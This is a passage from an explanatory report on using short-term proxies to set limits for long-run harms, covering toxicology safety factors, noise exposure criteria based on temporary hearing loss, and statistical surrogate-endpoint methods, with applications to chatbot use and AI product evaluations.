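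To support a tenfold factor for differences among people, Dourson and Stara used 490 dose–response curves for lethal doses in rats. A steeper curve means the animals are more alike in sensitivity. If the slope is b, cutting the dose by a factor of 10^(3/b) reduces deaths from half the animals to about one in 700. The average slope was 7.8, which gives a factor of only 2.4, and a factor of 10 was enough for 92% of the curves. Dourson and Stara point out that this support is indirect, because a limit doesn't start from a lethal dose. Laboratory rats are also much more alike than people are. Dourson and Stara estimated from some Soviet work on children and adults that human sensitivity might vary 18- to 30-fold.

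The default factor of 100 is nonetheless still in use. Bennekou, Allende and colleagues (2026) updated the European Food Safety Authority's rules in October 2026 in *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors*. They kept the factor because so many countries use it that changing it would take an international agreement, but they recommended that an international group of experts examine its basis.

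### How well short studies predict long ones

The factor for longer exposure has the best evidence, because toxicologists have often tested the same chemical for a few months and then for two years. Dividing the no-effect dose in the short study by the no-effect dose in the long one shows how large the factor should have been.

Dourson and Stara had 52 such ratios for rats and dogs, some based on the lowest harmful dose instead of the highest harmless one. The short studies lasted 92 days on average. More than half of the ratios were 2 or less, and about 96% were below 10. McNamara collected 41 ratios for other chemicals. In 34 of them, the longer study gave a no-effect dose at least as high as the shorter one, and none of the rest reached 3.

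Zarn and O'Brien (2017), in *Current pesticide dietary risk assessment in light of comparable animal study NOAELs*, had far more data. They compared short studies of pesticides in rats with two-year studies of the same pesticides:

| Length of the short study | Number of pesticides | Average ratio | Ratio that 1 in 20 exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 257 | 2.5 | 38.8 |
| 4 weeks | 129 | 2.1 | 21.5 |
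| 13 weeks | 253 | 1.7 | 12.5 |

(The averages are geometric means, which a few huge ratios do not distort much.)

For an ordinary pesticide, a factor of 10 is therefore more than enough. If the ratio in the worked example had been 1.7 instead of 20, the right limit would have been about 0.29, and the regulator's 0.05 would have been nearly six times stricter than necessary. But for about a dozen of the 253 pesticides, the ratio was above 12.5, so a factor of 10 was too small. The highest ratios are also larger when the study is shorter. A regulator with only two weeks of data who wants to be right 19 times out of 20 would need a factor of nearly 40.

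Zarn and O'Brien think much of the apparent effect of time comes from the way toxicologists design their studies. A no-effect dose has to be one of the doses tested. Suppose a short study and a long one both test 5, 50 and 500 milligrams, and harm begins at 60 in the short study and 45 in the long one. The short study gives a no-effect dose of 50 and the long one gives 5. The ratio is 10, although the true threshold fell by only a quarter. When Zarn and O'Brien left out studies with doses more than eightfold apart, the average ratio for 13-week studies fell to 1.4, and the ratio that one in 20 exceeded fell to 10. Growth also distorts the comparison, because rats eat less for their weight as they age. The average dose in a two-year study is therefore well below the dose the young animals got.

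Zarn and O'Brien conclude that most pesticides are about as potent over a few weeks as over a lifetime. If so, the tenfold factor is generous, but assessors also can't assume that a burst of heavy exposure is safe just because it is short. When assessors regard a pesticide as not acutely toxic, they compare the lifelong limit with average consumption and do not check for temporary peaks. Someone who eats many peaches in season might exceed the limit for weeks. Babies are a more common case. According to *Focus on Chronic Exposure for Deriving Drinking Water Guidance Underestimates Potential Risk*, a baby in its first month drinks 8.6 times as much water for its weight as the average person.

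Regulators also disagree about whether the factor should fit the average chemical or nearly all of them. Under REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, the default factor is 2 for a 90-day study and 6 for a four-week one. *Sensory irritation as a basis for setting occupational exposure limits* traces both numbers to the geometric means of measured ratios. A factor equal to the average will be too small for many of the chemicals it applies to. In the worked example, it would have given a limit of 0.25, which is ten times too high. Bennekou and colleagues describe uncertainty factors as tending to be conservative, but a factor set at the average is hard to call conservative.

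Still, some substances need no factor for time. ECETOC, a research body funded by the chemical industry, has argued this for substances that act only where they touch the body. It cites formaldehyde, whose no-effect concentration in animals does not fall as exposure gets longer. Under a sensible REACH rule for such cases, assessors do not apply the factor for going from 90 days to a lifetime if a four-week study and a 90-day study give about the same no-effect concentration.

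All of this depends on having both short-term and long-term studies of many chemicals. Nobody has a comparable set of studies on chatbots. The gap between the short and long durations is also wider for chatbots. Thirteen weeks is an eighth of a two-year rat study, whereas a four-week chatbot trial covers about one five-hundredth of 40 years of use.

### Treating equal temporary hearing loss as equal danger

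After hours of loud noise, people hear less well for a while. Audiologists measure this by comparing a person's hearing threshold, the quietest sound they can detect, before and after the noise. *Temporary and Permanent Noise-Induced Threshold Shifts* (Ryan, Kujawa and colleagues, 2016) defines a temporary threshold shift as a rise in the threshold that later disappears completely, and a permanent threshold shift as whatever part of the rise never goes away. Both are in decibels (dB), a scale on which every 10 dB means ten times the power, so after a 20 dB shift a sound needs a hundred times the power to be just audible.

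The temporary shift was an obvious proxy because it can be measured in an afternoon. *What is the safe noise exposure level to prevent noise-induced hearing loss?* points out that following people's noise exposure over a lifetime would take more than 80 years.

In 1966 CHABA, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences and National Research Council, published noise criteria that relied on it. Suter (1992), in *The Relationship of the Exchange Rate to Noise-Induced Hearing Loss*, a report for NIOSH, lists the committee's three postulates:

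1. The temporary shift two minutes after the noise stops is a consistent measure of the effect of a day's exposure.
2. All exposures that produce the same temporary shift are equally hazardous.
3. The permanent loss after many years of eight-hour days is about the same as the temporary shift in a normal ear after one such day.

With these postulates, the committee could turn short experiments into limits for a working life. It first decided to accept permanent losses of up to 10 dB for sounds at 1,000 hertz and below, 15 dB at 2,000 hertz, and 20 dB at 3,000 hertz and above. Under the third postulate, those were also the largest acceptable temporary shifts after a day's noise. Under the second postulate, any pattern of noise that produced exactly those shifts in the laboratory was at the limit, whether it was a steady hum all day or short loud bursts with rests between them. The committee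 joined these points into curves.

Those figures were for the typical worker. The committee also predicted how much hearing more susceptible people would lose after ten years or more at the limit:

| Pitch of the sound | Typical worker | Worker at the most susceptible 20% mark | Worker at the most susceptible 10% mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Hz | 10 dB | 20 dB | 30 dB |
| 2,000 Hz | 15 dB | 30 dB | 45 dB |
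| 3,000 Hz | 20 dB | 40 dB | 60 dB |

A worker could therefore stay within the criteria and lose 60 dB at 3,000 hertz. The EPA later called the permitted losses excessive. That objection doesn't depend on whether the postulates are true. Even a perfect proxy would have produced a weak limit, because the committee had decided to accept a good deal of harm.

The committee had hearing tests from factory workers for long, unbroken noise, so it did not rely on temporary shifts for everything. It had no such data for short bursts and interrupted noise. The curves for those exposures depended on the second postulate, and the committee warned that there was little direct evidence for it. Ward (1968), in *Proposed Damage-Risk Criterion for Impulse Noise (Gunfire)*, extended the method to soldiers' weapons and warned that the criterion relied heavily on a consistent relation between temporary and permanent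 loss, and that this "may after all be incorrect".

### How the curves became a legal limit

The committee's curves were too complicated for most employers. In 1967 a group from five technical societies suggested that a simple rule came close enough: each time the exposure is halved, the noise may be 5 dB louder. The US government adopted the 5 dB rule for its contractors in 1969, and OSHA uses it today. The legal limit is 90 dBA over eight hours. (The A means that the meter gives each pitch a weight, much as photobiologists weight ultraviolet light by how strongly it burns.) At a level of L decibels the rule gives:

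hours allowed = 8 ÷ 2^((L − 90) ÷ 5)

If a noise limit allows eight hours at 90 dBA and halves the time for every 5 dB increase, it allows two hours at 100 dBA. Many European countries halve the time for every 3 dB instead, on the principle that equal sound energy does equal damage. Starting from the same eight hours at 90 dBA, the 3 dB rule would allow only 48 minutes at 100 dBA.

The American rule allows extra time because ears recover during breaks. The committee's curves allowed louder noise only if the quiet periods were long enough and evenly spaced. Simplifying the rule removed these conditions, so a worker can now legally spend the full two hours at 100 dBA without a break. The EPA called this a distortion of the criteria.

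Animal experiments support the 3 dB rule for unbroken noise. Suter summarises an experiment by Ward and Nelson, who discuss the question in *On the Equal-Energy Hypothesis Relative to Damage-Risk Criteria in the Chinchilla*. Groups of chinchillas heard 114 dB for four hours, 117 dB for two hours, 120 dB for one hour or 123 dB for half an hour. All the groups received the same energy and suffered roughly the same permanent hearing loss at high pitches. Breaks in the noise reduce the damage, and can reduce it by more than the 5 dB rule assumes when the bursts of noise are short. But Suter thought it unlikely that breaks in real factories were long or quiet enough to justify the 5 dB rule.

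### Why two of the postulates failed

William Melnick reviewed the human research in 1991 and rejected two of the three postulates. In 1992, Suter explained the problems with the second and third.

The third postulate is that the temporary hearing shift after a day of noise matches the permanent loss after years of it. Nobody had validated this. The best evidence Suter could find was a 1970 study in which the two were weakly correlated in the same workers, and that correlation was between temporary shift at middle pitches and permanent loss at high ones.

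The second postulate failed because ears can take different lengths of time to recover from the same shift. In 1970 Ward, who had helped to write the criteria, exposed young adults with normal hearing to noise that the criteria allowed. Their temporary shifts were as small as the committee had predicted, but some of them recovered unexpectedly slowly. Recovery always took longer after interrupted high-pitched noise than after continuous noise that had caused the same shift. Workers who are exposed again the next morning before their hearing has recovered are at greater risk of permanent loss.

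A researcher named Mills sat in a 92.5 dB noise for 19.5 hours. His hearing threshold shifted by 27.5 dB and took between four and seven days to recover. Researchers had thought that only very large shifts, of 40 or 50 dB, recovered slowly.

The committee also set the limit for quiet too high. It had measured recovery in a silent laboratory, but under its criteria, levels of up to 84 to 97 dB, depending on pitch, counted as quiet enough for recovery. Later experiments suggested that the true limit was about 65 dB for high-pitched sounds and 70 dB for low ones.

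The temporary shift is still a useful warning. *Noise-Induced Hearing Loss* notes that noise that at first causes only temporary loss can cause permanent loss if the exposure is repeated, so a worker whose hearing is dull every evening has good reason to worry. An early test of the criteria, *Threshold Shift and Noise Exposure*, suggested that they might be too cautious about variable noise and noise in a narrow band of pitches. Ryan and colleagues also mention a recent suggestion that the first 10 to 15 dB of a temporary shift may be the ear adjusting to loud surroundings rather than an injury. If that is right, much of the range the committee used to set its limits was normal adjustment.

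### Predicting who will lose their hearing

The best long-term test of the temporary shift is an Austrian study, *Early prognosis of noise-induced hearing loss* (Moshammer, Kundi and colleagues, 2015). The researchers recruited 311 apprentices between 1982 and 1989, at their first health check. Each apprentice listened to a low-pitched noise of 100 dBA for 20 minutes, and the researchers measured the temporary shift at 4,000 hertz. They then tested the apprentices' hearing every three to five years, for 13 years on average.

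The initial shift predicted permanent loss, as did how long people had worked in noise and how often they wore ear protection. With a cut-off of 14 dB, the test picked out 82% of those who went on to lose 20 dB or more (its sensitivity) and cleared 53% of those who did not (its specificity).

That is better than chance, but it isn't much use for advising one person. Suppose that 20 apprentices out of 100 will eventually lose 20 dB or more. The test would flag about 16 of them and miss 4. It would also flag about 38 of the 80 who won't. Fewer than a third of the 54 people flagged would go on to lose that much hearing.

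Moshammer and colleagues recommended the test for routine use on new workers, but NIOSH opposed this. Themann (2014), in *First, Do No Harm*, argued that false alarms would frighten workers and might make them lose jobs or promotions, while those who passed might stop using ear protection. Themann gives a false-positive rate of 30%, but the published specificity implies 47%. The lower figure may be false positives as a share of all workers tested. The test noise was above the level NIOSH recommends, and some apprentices had temporary threshold shifts of up to 38 dB. Themann saw little reason to take the risk, since employers already know how to protect everyone by making workplaces quieter and providing earplugs that fit.

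The Austrian study also does little to confirm or refute the 1966 postulates. Every apprentice heard the same test noise, so the results concern which people are vulnerable. The committee needed to know which noises are dangerous, and a measurement that ranks people fairly well can still rank noises badly.

### Nerve damage behind a normal hearing test

Themann also objected that the test might do permanent damage even in people whose hearing came back. Until 2009 most researchers thought a single temporary shift was harmless. They had usually found nothing wrong when they looked inside the ears of animals that had recovered.

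That year Kujawa and Liberman reported on mice that had heard a 100 dB noise for two hours. *Commentary on the regulatory implications of noise-induced cochlear neuropathy* (Dobie and Humes, 2017) describes the results. A day later the mice's hearing thresholds had risen by about 40 dB. After three days the shift was half that, and after two weeks it was gone. The cells that detect sound had survived, but many had lost some of their connections to the auditory nerve, apparently for good. A later study showed that the missing nerve fibres were ones that respond only to louder sounds. People probably need these fibres to follow speech in a noisy room, but a standard hearing test would not reveal their loss because it measures the quietest sound a person can hear.

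Dobie and Humes make a strong case that it was premature to conclude, as several researchers had, that official noise limits were too high. The nerve damage in the mice appeared only after very large threshold shifts that took more than a day to recover from, which experts had regarded as a danger sign since the 1960s. Mice exposed to 91 dB had a shift of about 30 dB the next day but no nerve damage. Dobie and Humes found no evidence that noise within OSHA's limit causes a shift lasting more than a day in people.

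Mice are also more sensitive to noise damage than people. In similar experiments, it took 105 dB to give people the kind of lasting shift that mice got from 91 dB. Adding that 14 dB difference to the 100 dB that damaged the mice's nerves gives an equivalent for people of 114 dB for two hours. An acoustical engineer whom Dobie and Humes consulted had never found an uninterrupted exposure like that in more than 10,000 workplace surveys.

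They acknowledge that the 14 dB figure is rough because it comes from a single pair of experiments. It also relies on the temporary shift to compare the species, which assumes that nerve damage increases with the temporary shift in people as it does in mice. That assumption is part of the dispute. Without the 14 dB adjustment, the exposure that damaged the mice is equivalent to 91 dBA over eight hours by OSHA's method, only 1 dB above the legal limit.

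The largest gap is that the mice heard the noise once, while a factory worker hears it every day for decades. Nobody has shown whether small daily shifts that recover overnight gradually damage the nerve. Dobie and Humes write that it would be "equally premature" to conclude that noise within the limit cannot cause such damage.

### More of the same harm, or a different one

Toxicologists can defend a factor of 10 for longer exposure because they have hundreds of ratios between the harmless doses found in short and long studies. Those ratios show how much the harmless dose falls when rats keep eating the same chemical and researchers keep looking for roughly the same kinds of damage. A liver that is slightly enlarged after three months may be diseased after two years, or a smaller dose may be enough to enlarge it. The factor is large enough for all but the few chemicals whose harmless dose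 falls the most.

Setting a limit by dividing a harmless dose by a safety factor can't be relied on for every kind of harm. Dourson and Stara exclude carcinogens from the method because there is no agreed threshold below which they are harmless. For nerve loss from noise, a regulator could cut the permitted temporary hearing loss from 20 dB to 10 or to 2, but would have no way to tell which of these limits protects the nerve. The mouse experiments give some idea of where the damage begins, because researchers counted the nerve connections under a microscope and so measured the slow harm directly, without needing the proxy.

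A large enough safety factor may still prevent a harm that nobody had in mind, since less exposure usually means less of every harm it causes. Dow's rats were unharmed by vinyl chloride at 50 ppm. Dividing that by 1,000 would have given 0.05 ppm, a twentieth of today's legal limit on average exposure. This is an argument for large margins when little is known. But Mutscheller also used a safety factor, ten, and his X-ray limit was still many times too high. Nobody could have worked out the right factor from the early effect in either case, and the right size for the safety buffers that some AI developers leave below a capability threshold can't be worked out that way either.

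Regulators are more honest when they add a factor for missing studies, because this acknowledges that there may be other harms. But they have to choose its size by judgement, without a set of measured ratios to base it on. If a regulator took the daily amount of chatbot use that caused no trouble in a month-long trial and divided it by ten to allow for longer use, the resulting limit would be cautious only if years of use caused the same kind of trouble the trial looked for.

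## Testing whether a proxy predicts the long-run outcome

Drug companies often need to know whether a treatment prolongs life before enough patients have died to settle the question. So they measure something that changes sooner, such as the size of a tumour, and hope that it predicts survival. Since the 1980s statisticians have developed ways of testing whether a quick measurement can stand in for a slow outcome. Economists and internet companies have since used these methods to study cash grants and website changes. Nearly all of this work is about benefits. The mathematics is the same for harms, but proxies may not predict them equally well.

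### Prentice's condition

Call the treatment or exposure T, the proxy S and the long-run outcome Y. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, argued that S counts as a surrogate for Y only if a test of whether the treatment affects S is also a valid test of whether it affects Y. In practice, statisticians look for this condition:

P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

The condition means that once you know a person's proxy value, knowing whether they had the treatment doesn't help you predict their outcome any better. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) gives the example of tumour surgery. If tumour size meets the condition, patients whose tumours are now the same size have the same life expectancy, whether or not they had surgery. The treatment must also change the proxy, and the proxy must predict the outcome. Molenberghs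 (2002) notes that the condition matches Prentice's definition exactly only for yes-or-no measurements, such as alive or dead.

The condition fails if the treatment also affects the outcome by a path that bypasses the proxy. For example, two sunbed users with equally red skin may have different risks of cancer if one lay under a lamp that emits more long-wave ultraviolet. Hung and Chen point out in *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) that data cannot reveal such a path if nobody has recorded the treatment and the long-run outcome for the same people. Regulators facing a new hazard usually lack those records, so they have to argue from biology or psychology that no bypassing path exists.

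The condition can also fail because of a hidden common cause, even if the whole effect passes through the proxy. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) gives an example from video streaming. People with more free time watch more and are more likely to keep their subscriptions. If a new feature makes people watch more, a subscriber who watches ten hours a week without it probably has more free time than one who watches ten hours with it, and is therefore more likely to stay. So among people who watch the same amount, having the feature predicts cancelling, even though the feature only increases viewing.

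### The surrogate paradox

Heart attack survivors with many extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, so doctors once had good reason to treat the extra beats, and several drugs suppressed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs also prevented deaths. It enrolled patients whose extra beats could be suppressed by a drug and randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo.

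The organisers stopped the trial of two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients on them were dying. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch (1991). That is roughly one extra death for every 21 patients treated with drugs that a regulator would have approved if it had looked only at extra heartbeats.

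Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a proxy that goes with better outcomes but still makes the outcome worse. In CAST, the drugs probably affected survival through a path that bypassed the proxy. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that deaths from disturbed heart rhythm rose 3.6-fold, which suggests that the drugs set off fatal rhythms while suppressing the harmless-looking ones. The same review argues that doctors then drew too broad a lesson by extending the result to other kinds of heart disease without direct evidence. CAST had enrolled people at unusually high risk after a heart attack.

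*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging the danger in advance. The first is whether the treatment might worsen the outcome through a path that doesn't involve the proxy. The second is whether a common cause might explain why the proxy is associated with better outcomes. The third is whether the treatment might change the proxy in some people while the outcome depends on the proxy in others.

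The last possibility is easy to miss in an average. Bibaut and colleagues describe a version of it in streaming, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose 90 of every 100 subscribers would stay regardless, and a change to the service makes them watch an hour more each week. The other ten are thinking of leaving, and the change makes them watch half an hour less. Average viewing rises by 0.85 hours a week, even though more subscribers cancel.

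### Comparing effects across many interventions

Even a proxy that passes Prentice's test for one drug may not help with the next. To find out whether it will, researchers can collect many past interventions for which someone measured both effects, and check whether the ones that changed the proxy more also changed the outcome more. The degree to which they did is the proxy's trial-level validity. A common summary is the squared correlation between the two sets of effects:

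R² = Cov(τ_S, τ_Y)² ÷ (Var(τ_S) × Var(τ_Y))

Here τ_S is an intervention's true effect on the proxy and τ_Y is its true effect on the outcome. Zarn and O'Brien's comparison of short and long pesticide studies provides similar evidence, because each pesticide is a separate case.

In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) used two constructed examples to prove that neither trial-level validity nor Prentice's condition implies the other. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, wanted to know when a company can release a change to an AI product because it scored better on an offline test, without first trying it on users.

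In one example, every intervention affects the outcome only through the proxy, so Prentice's condition holds each time. But the link between proxy and outcome differs from one intervention to the next:

| Effect on the proxy | Change in outcome per unit of proxy | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1 |

All four interventions are equally common and raise the proxy, but two of them lower the outcome. A bigger rise in the proxy doesn't make a fall in the outcome less likely.

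In the other example, every intervention changes the proxy and the outcome by the same amount, so the effect on one perfectly predicts the effect on the other. But each person's proxy reading also contains random noise, so even when the reading is known, knowing whether the person had the treatment still helps to predict their outcome, and Prentice's condition fails.

For setting limits, trial-level validity is usually the more useful of the two, because a regulator has to decide about the next product. It is also hard to estimate, because noise in the measurements makes a good proxy look bad. Schultzberg illustrates this with an AI customer-support agent. The proxy is an offline score for how often the agent's replies are correct, and the outcome is how often customers' problems really get solved. Suppose that R² is truly 0.6. Across past changes to the agent, true effects on the score have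 a variance of 4 and measurement error adds 1, so 4/5 of the observed variance is real. For the outcome, the true variance and the error are both 0.09, so half is real. The R² that the company calculates will then tend towards

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

Subtracting the known measurement variances before calculating R² corrects for measurement noise. In simulations with 200 past interventions, a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal, the uncorrected R² averaged about 0.13 and the corrected R² about 0.53.

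Even a fairly good proxy leaves a lot of uncertainty about any single decision. In the support-agent example, a change that improves the measured score by x percentage points should improve real solutions by about

0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

percentage points, give or take a standard deviation of 0.22. To be 90% sure that the true effect is positive, the company needs the prediction to be 1.28 standard deviations above zero, which means a score improvement of at least 2.94 points. Only 14% of changes would reach that. Another 6% would do badly enough for the company to drop them, and the remaining 80% would need an experiment on users.

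Schultzberg also tried the method on real data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked. Across 183 interventions, the corrected R² was only 0.023. Both measurements were fairly precise, so noise does not explain the low value. To be 90% sure of more clicks, a headline's clarity score would have had to rise by 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. This result isn't very surprising, because a clear headline isn't necessarily a tempting one, and the test did not involve a slow outcome. But many people would have thought the clarity score a sensible proxy before seeing the data.

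Combining different kinds of intervention can produce the opposite error. Suppose one group of changes lowers both the proxy and the outcome by 3 on average, while another raises both by 3. Within each group the two effects are unrelated, each with a variance of 1. Pooling the groups gives an R² of 0.81, although the proxy is useless for choosing between two changes of the same kind. Schultzberg regards validating benchmarks across AI models of very different ability as an extreme case.

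More data does not fix a biased measurement either. In another of Schultzberg's examples, an AI grader recognises 90% of the old system's good answers but only 87% of the new system's. That difference makes a real improvement of 2 percentage points look like a decline of 0.25 points, and grading more answers only makes the wrong figure more precise.

### The surrogate index

If no single proxy captures every path to the long-run outcome, several together may capture more of them. Chetty, Athey and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine short-term measurements into one prediction of the long-run outcome. Bernard and colleagues explain the method with the example of a cash grant to the parents of eight-year-olds. Researchers want to know whether the grant helps the children finish secondary school, but have followed them for only two years.

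They need a second set of data on other children who have already reached 18. In that older data, they first estimate how graduation depends on measurements at age ten, such as school enrolment, test scores and height:

h(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Here S is the set of short-term measurements and X is background information such as the parents' education. Next, they use h to predict graduation for each child in the experiment. Finally, they subtract the average prediction in the control group from the average in the group whose parents received the grant:

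estimated long-run effect = average of h(S, X) with the grant − average of h(S, X) without it

Suppose, using invented numbers, that being enrolled at ten adds 40 percentage points to a child's predicted chance of graduating, and each extra test mark adds 0.3 percentage points. If the grant raises enrolment by 5 percentage points and scores by 4 marks, its estimated effect on graduation is 0.05 × 40 + 4 × 0.3 = 3.2 percentage points.

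This works under three assumptions. First, nothing unmeasured influences both who gets the grant and how the children do. Randomising the grant ensures this. Second, the relation between the early measurements and graduation is the same in both sets of data. Third, the measurements, together with the background information, meet Prentice's condition. The third assumption fails if the grant also makes children more confident, confidence helps them graduate, and nobody measured it.

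### How well the index has predicted

Bernard and colleagues tested the index on nine randomised trials with results covering 5 to 20 years. The programmes included deworming in Kenya, cash grants in Uganda and psychotherapy in Pakistan. For each trial, they measured the long-run effect directly, then predicted it from earlier surveys and compared the two.

The index was too low on average with all ten versions of the method they tried. With the version they concentrated on, the shortfall was 0.05 standard deviations of the outcome, nearly half the average true effect of 0.105. The shortfall also grew with the size of the effect. The average of the trend lines from the nine trials gives a prediction of about 0.09 for a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations.

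The index was tested under favourable conditions. Bernard and colleagues built it from each trial's own control group, so the two sets of data were about as similar as they could be. Many of their predictions also ran from one survey to a later one, so they covered only part of the 5 to 20 years. The error seemed to grow with the time between surveys, but that growth could have been chance. Researchers also tend to pay for long follow-ups when the early effects look large and lasting, which probably makes the long-run effects easier to predict.

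An index that better predicted individual people's outcomes was not noticeably better at estimating a programme's effect. The Austrian hearing test had a similar limitation, since it could rank apprentices by risk without showing which noises were dangerous. An early sign may identify which users will later be in trouble but still be a poor guide to whether a product change would help them.

Netflix has had better results over a much shorter period. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from the first 14 days of each experiment with results at 63 days. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. The 14-day predictions never favoured launching a change that proved significantly harmful at 63 days.

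That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, partly because most of the changes had no significant effect on either measure, so the conclusions would often have matched anyway. Of the changes that looked worth launching at two weeks, 79% still did at two months, and the early prediction missed 35% of those that were worth launching at two months. The researchers also averaged the long-run outcome over all 63 days, including the 14 they used to predict it.

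### When the long-run effect has the opposite sign

People who run experiments for internet companies mostly think that short-run effects rarely reverse in the long run. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 participants from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants expected a change's short-run and long-run effects to have the same sign, even if the size changed. Microsoft had looked for an experiment in which a significant effect was later followed by a significant effect in the opposite direction, without finding one. Participants also suspected that published accounts exaggerate the problem, because reversals make better stories.

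The exceptions fall mostly in a few areas, including the quality of what people see. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed that did less to demote clickbait and pages built to collect advertising money. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that after one month these users were more active than others by most measures, viewing about 0.4% more items, but after two years they were less active.

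When YouTube began to show fewer videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but it had recovered by three months and then rose above that of a comparison group. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, deliberately gave some users worse results. Those users worked harder at rewording their searches to finish the same task, then gradually came back less often. A company that counted searches for a week might have thought the worse version was more popular.

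These cases are a small share of all experiments, but they most resemble the harms people fear from AI, in which users like a product at first but it serves them badly later. The low overall rate of reversals is an average over thousands of changes to things like buttons and layouts, so a regulator who relied on it could underestimate the risk of such harms.

Studies of whether early activity predicts later activity cover the outcome companies want, which is for people to keep coming back. Higher activity doesn't necessarily mean greater well-being, since someone who depends on a product may use it more every year. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes to a feed seldom affect well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect, so there is much less evidence on whether early signs predict later harm to users than on whether early activity predicts later activity.

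### Which way the errors run

A missing pathway usually makes an estimate too small. Deworming might raise a child's later income partly through education, which the surveys measured, and partly through social skills, which they did not. An index based on education would capture only part of the benefit. The estimate is too small if the missing pathway affects the outcome in the same direction as the measured ones. If it has the opposite effect, the estimate will be too large, and if that effect is strong enough, the estimate will have the wrong sign, as in CAST.

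Prediction models add to the shortfall because they pull their predictions towards the middle to keep their average error low. In the nine development trials, Bernard and colleagues found that differences in predicted outcomes were only about 12% as large as the corresponding differences in true outcomes.

Hidden common causes tend to make estimates too large. A streaming company that estimates the value of an extra hour's viewing by comparing heavy and light viewers will also count the effect of free time. Bernard and colleagues saw signs of this when leaving out background information such as household wealth raised their estimates. The higher estimates were closer to the truth, but only because two errors partly cancelled, and the researchers advise against relying on that. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora, in which methods based on comparing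 users often gave biased estimates of the effect of advertising, sometimes with the wrong sign.

Repeated treatment in the older data can also inflate an estimate. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (Battocchi, Dillon and colleagues, 2021) considers a company that spends money on its customers to increase their purchases. Suppose one unit of spending raises purchases by 1 this month and 0.5 next month, so the true effect is 1.5. But in the past, for every unit a customer's purchases rose, the company spent another 0.4 units on that customer the next month. This later spending also raised purchases, and the index wrongly counts that increase as an effect of the early purchases. It gives 1.9, which is 27% too high. Battocchi and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the effect of later spending before they build the index.

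The reverse problem arises when the new exposure will continue. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, point out that the standard method estimates the lasting effect of a treatment that ends with the experiment. But a permanent change to a product keeps affecting people afterwards. If each further month of exposure adds to the effect, the standard estimate will be too low. At Pandora, the effects of increased advertising could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. Effects can also shrink as people get used to a change. When Pinterest introduced notification badges, daily use rose by 7% at first, but the effect later fell to 2.5%.

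Huang and colleagues tried to account for continuing exposure by predicting each period from the one before, with the treatment still in place. In two experiments on the Chinese social network WeChat, each with more than a million users, this method's forecasts had about 60% less bias than simpler ones.

There is no general rule for whether the inflation from hidden causes or the bias towards zero from missing pathways will be larger. In the nine development trials, the index came from comparing people within the control group, so it had both kinds of error, and the errors towards zero were larger. An index built from many past randomised experiments avoids much of the inflation from hidden causes, so missing pathways matter relatively more. An index built by comparing heavy and light users of a product could easily be too high.

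### From benefits to harms

The algebra is the same whether the outcome is good or bad. An estimate that is too close to zero is a cautious mistake when it understates a programme's benefit, but when it understates the harm from an exposure, a regulator who relies on it will set the limit too high. Bernard and colleagues suggest treating an estimated benefit as a reasonable lower bound on the true one. By the same reasoning, an estimated harm would be a lower bound on the real harm, provided that the unmeasured pathways are harmful too.

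Nobody has tested proxies for long-run harms nearly as well as proxies for long-run benefits. The nine development trials were all of programmes meant to help people. Internet companies stop obviously bad experiments early, so, as Sigerson and colleagues note, they have much more evidence on whether proxies predict good effects than bad ones. They mostly assume that proxies predict both in the same way.

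Missing an effect is also a more serious problem for a regulator than for a company. Zhang and colleagues calculated that Netflix could make up for the good changes it missed by running about 53% more experiments, which would be easy if each one took two weeks instead of two months. If a regulator's proxy likewise missed 35% of harmful exposures, testing more products would not protect the people already using the harmful ones.

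Many products, including AI, bring benefits quickly and harms slowly. An early measure of overall satisfaction would mostly capture the benefits, and the pathways it missed would push the long-run outcome in the opposite direction, as seems to have happened with Facebook's low-quality feed. A regulator could instead measure an early sign of the harm itself, such as loneliness. This avoids mixing benefits with harms, but it may still underestimate the harm if some of it develops in ways the early sign doesn't capture.

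Hidden causes could again push the estimate up. People who are already unhappy may become lonely early on and dependent later, whatever product they use. Some trials have randomly assigned people to use a chatbot, which shows how the chatbot affects loneliness in the first month. But the index requires an estimate of how much of the link between early loneliness and later dependence is causal, which this random assignment doesn't provide.

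Researchers can find out whether a proxy predicts the long-run outcome only by following some people for long enough to see that outcome. Checking an existing index doesn't take many such studies, and participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop thought that even one or a few long experiments would teach a company a great deal. But building an index entirely from experiments takes at least one long experiment for each short-term measurement in it, and many of the companies did not have that many.

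## Setting a limit on how people use AI

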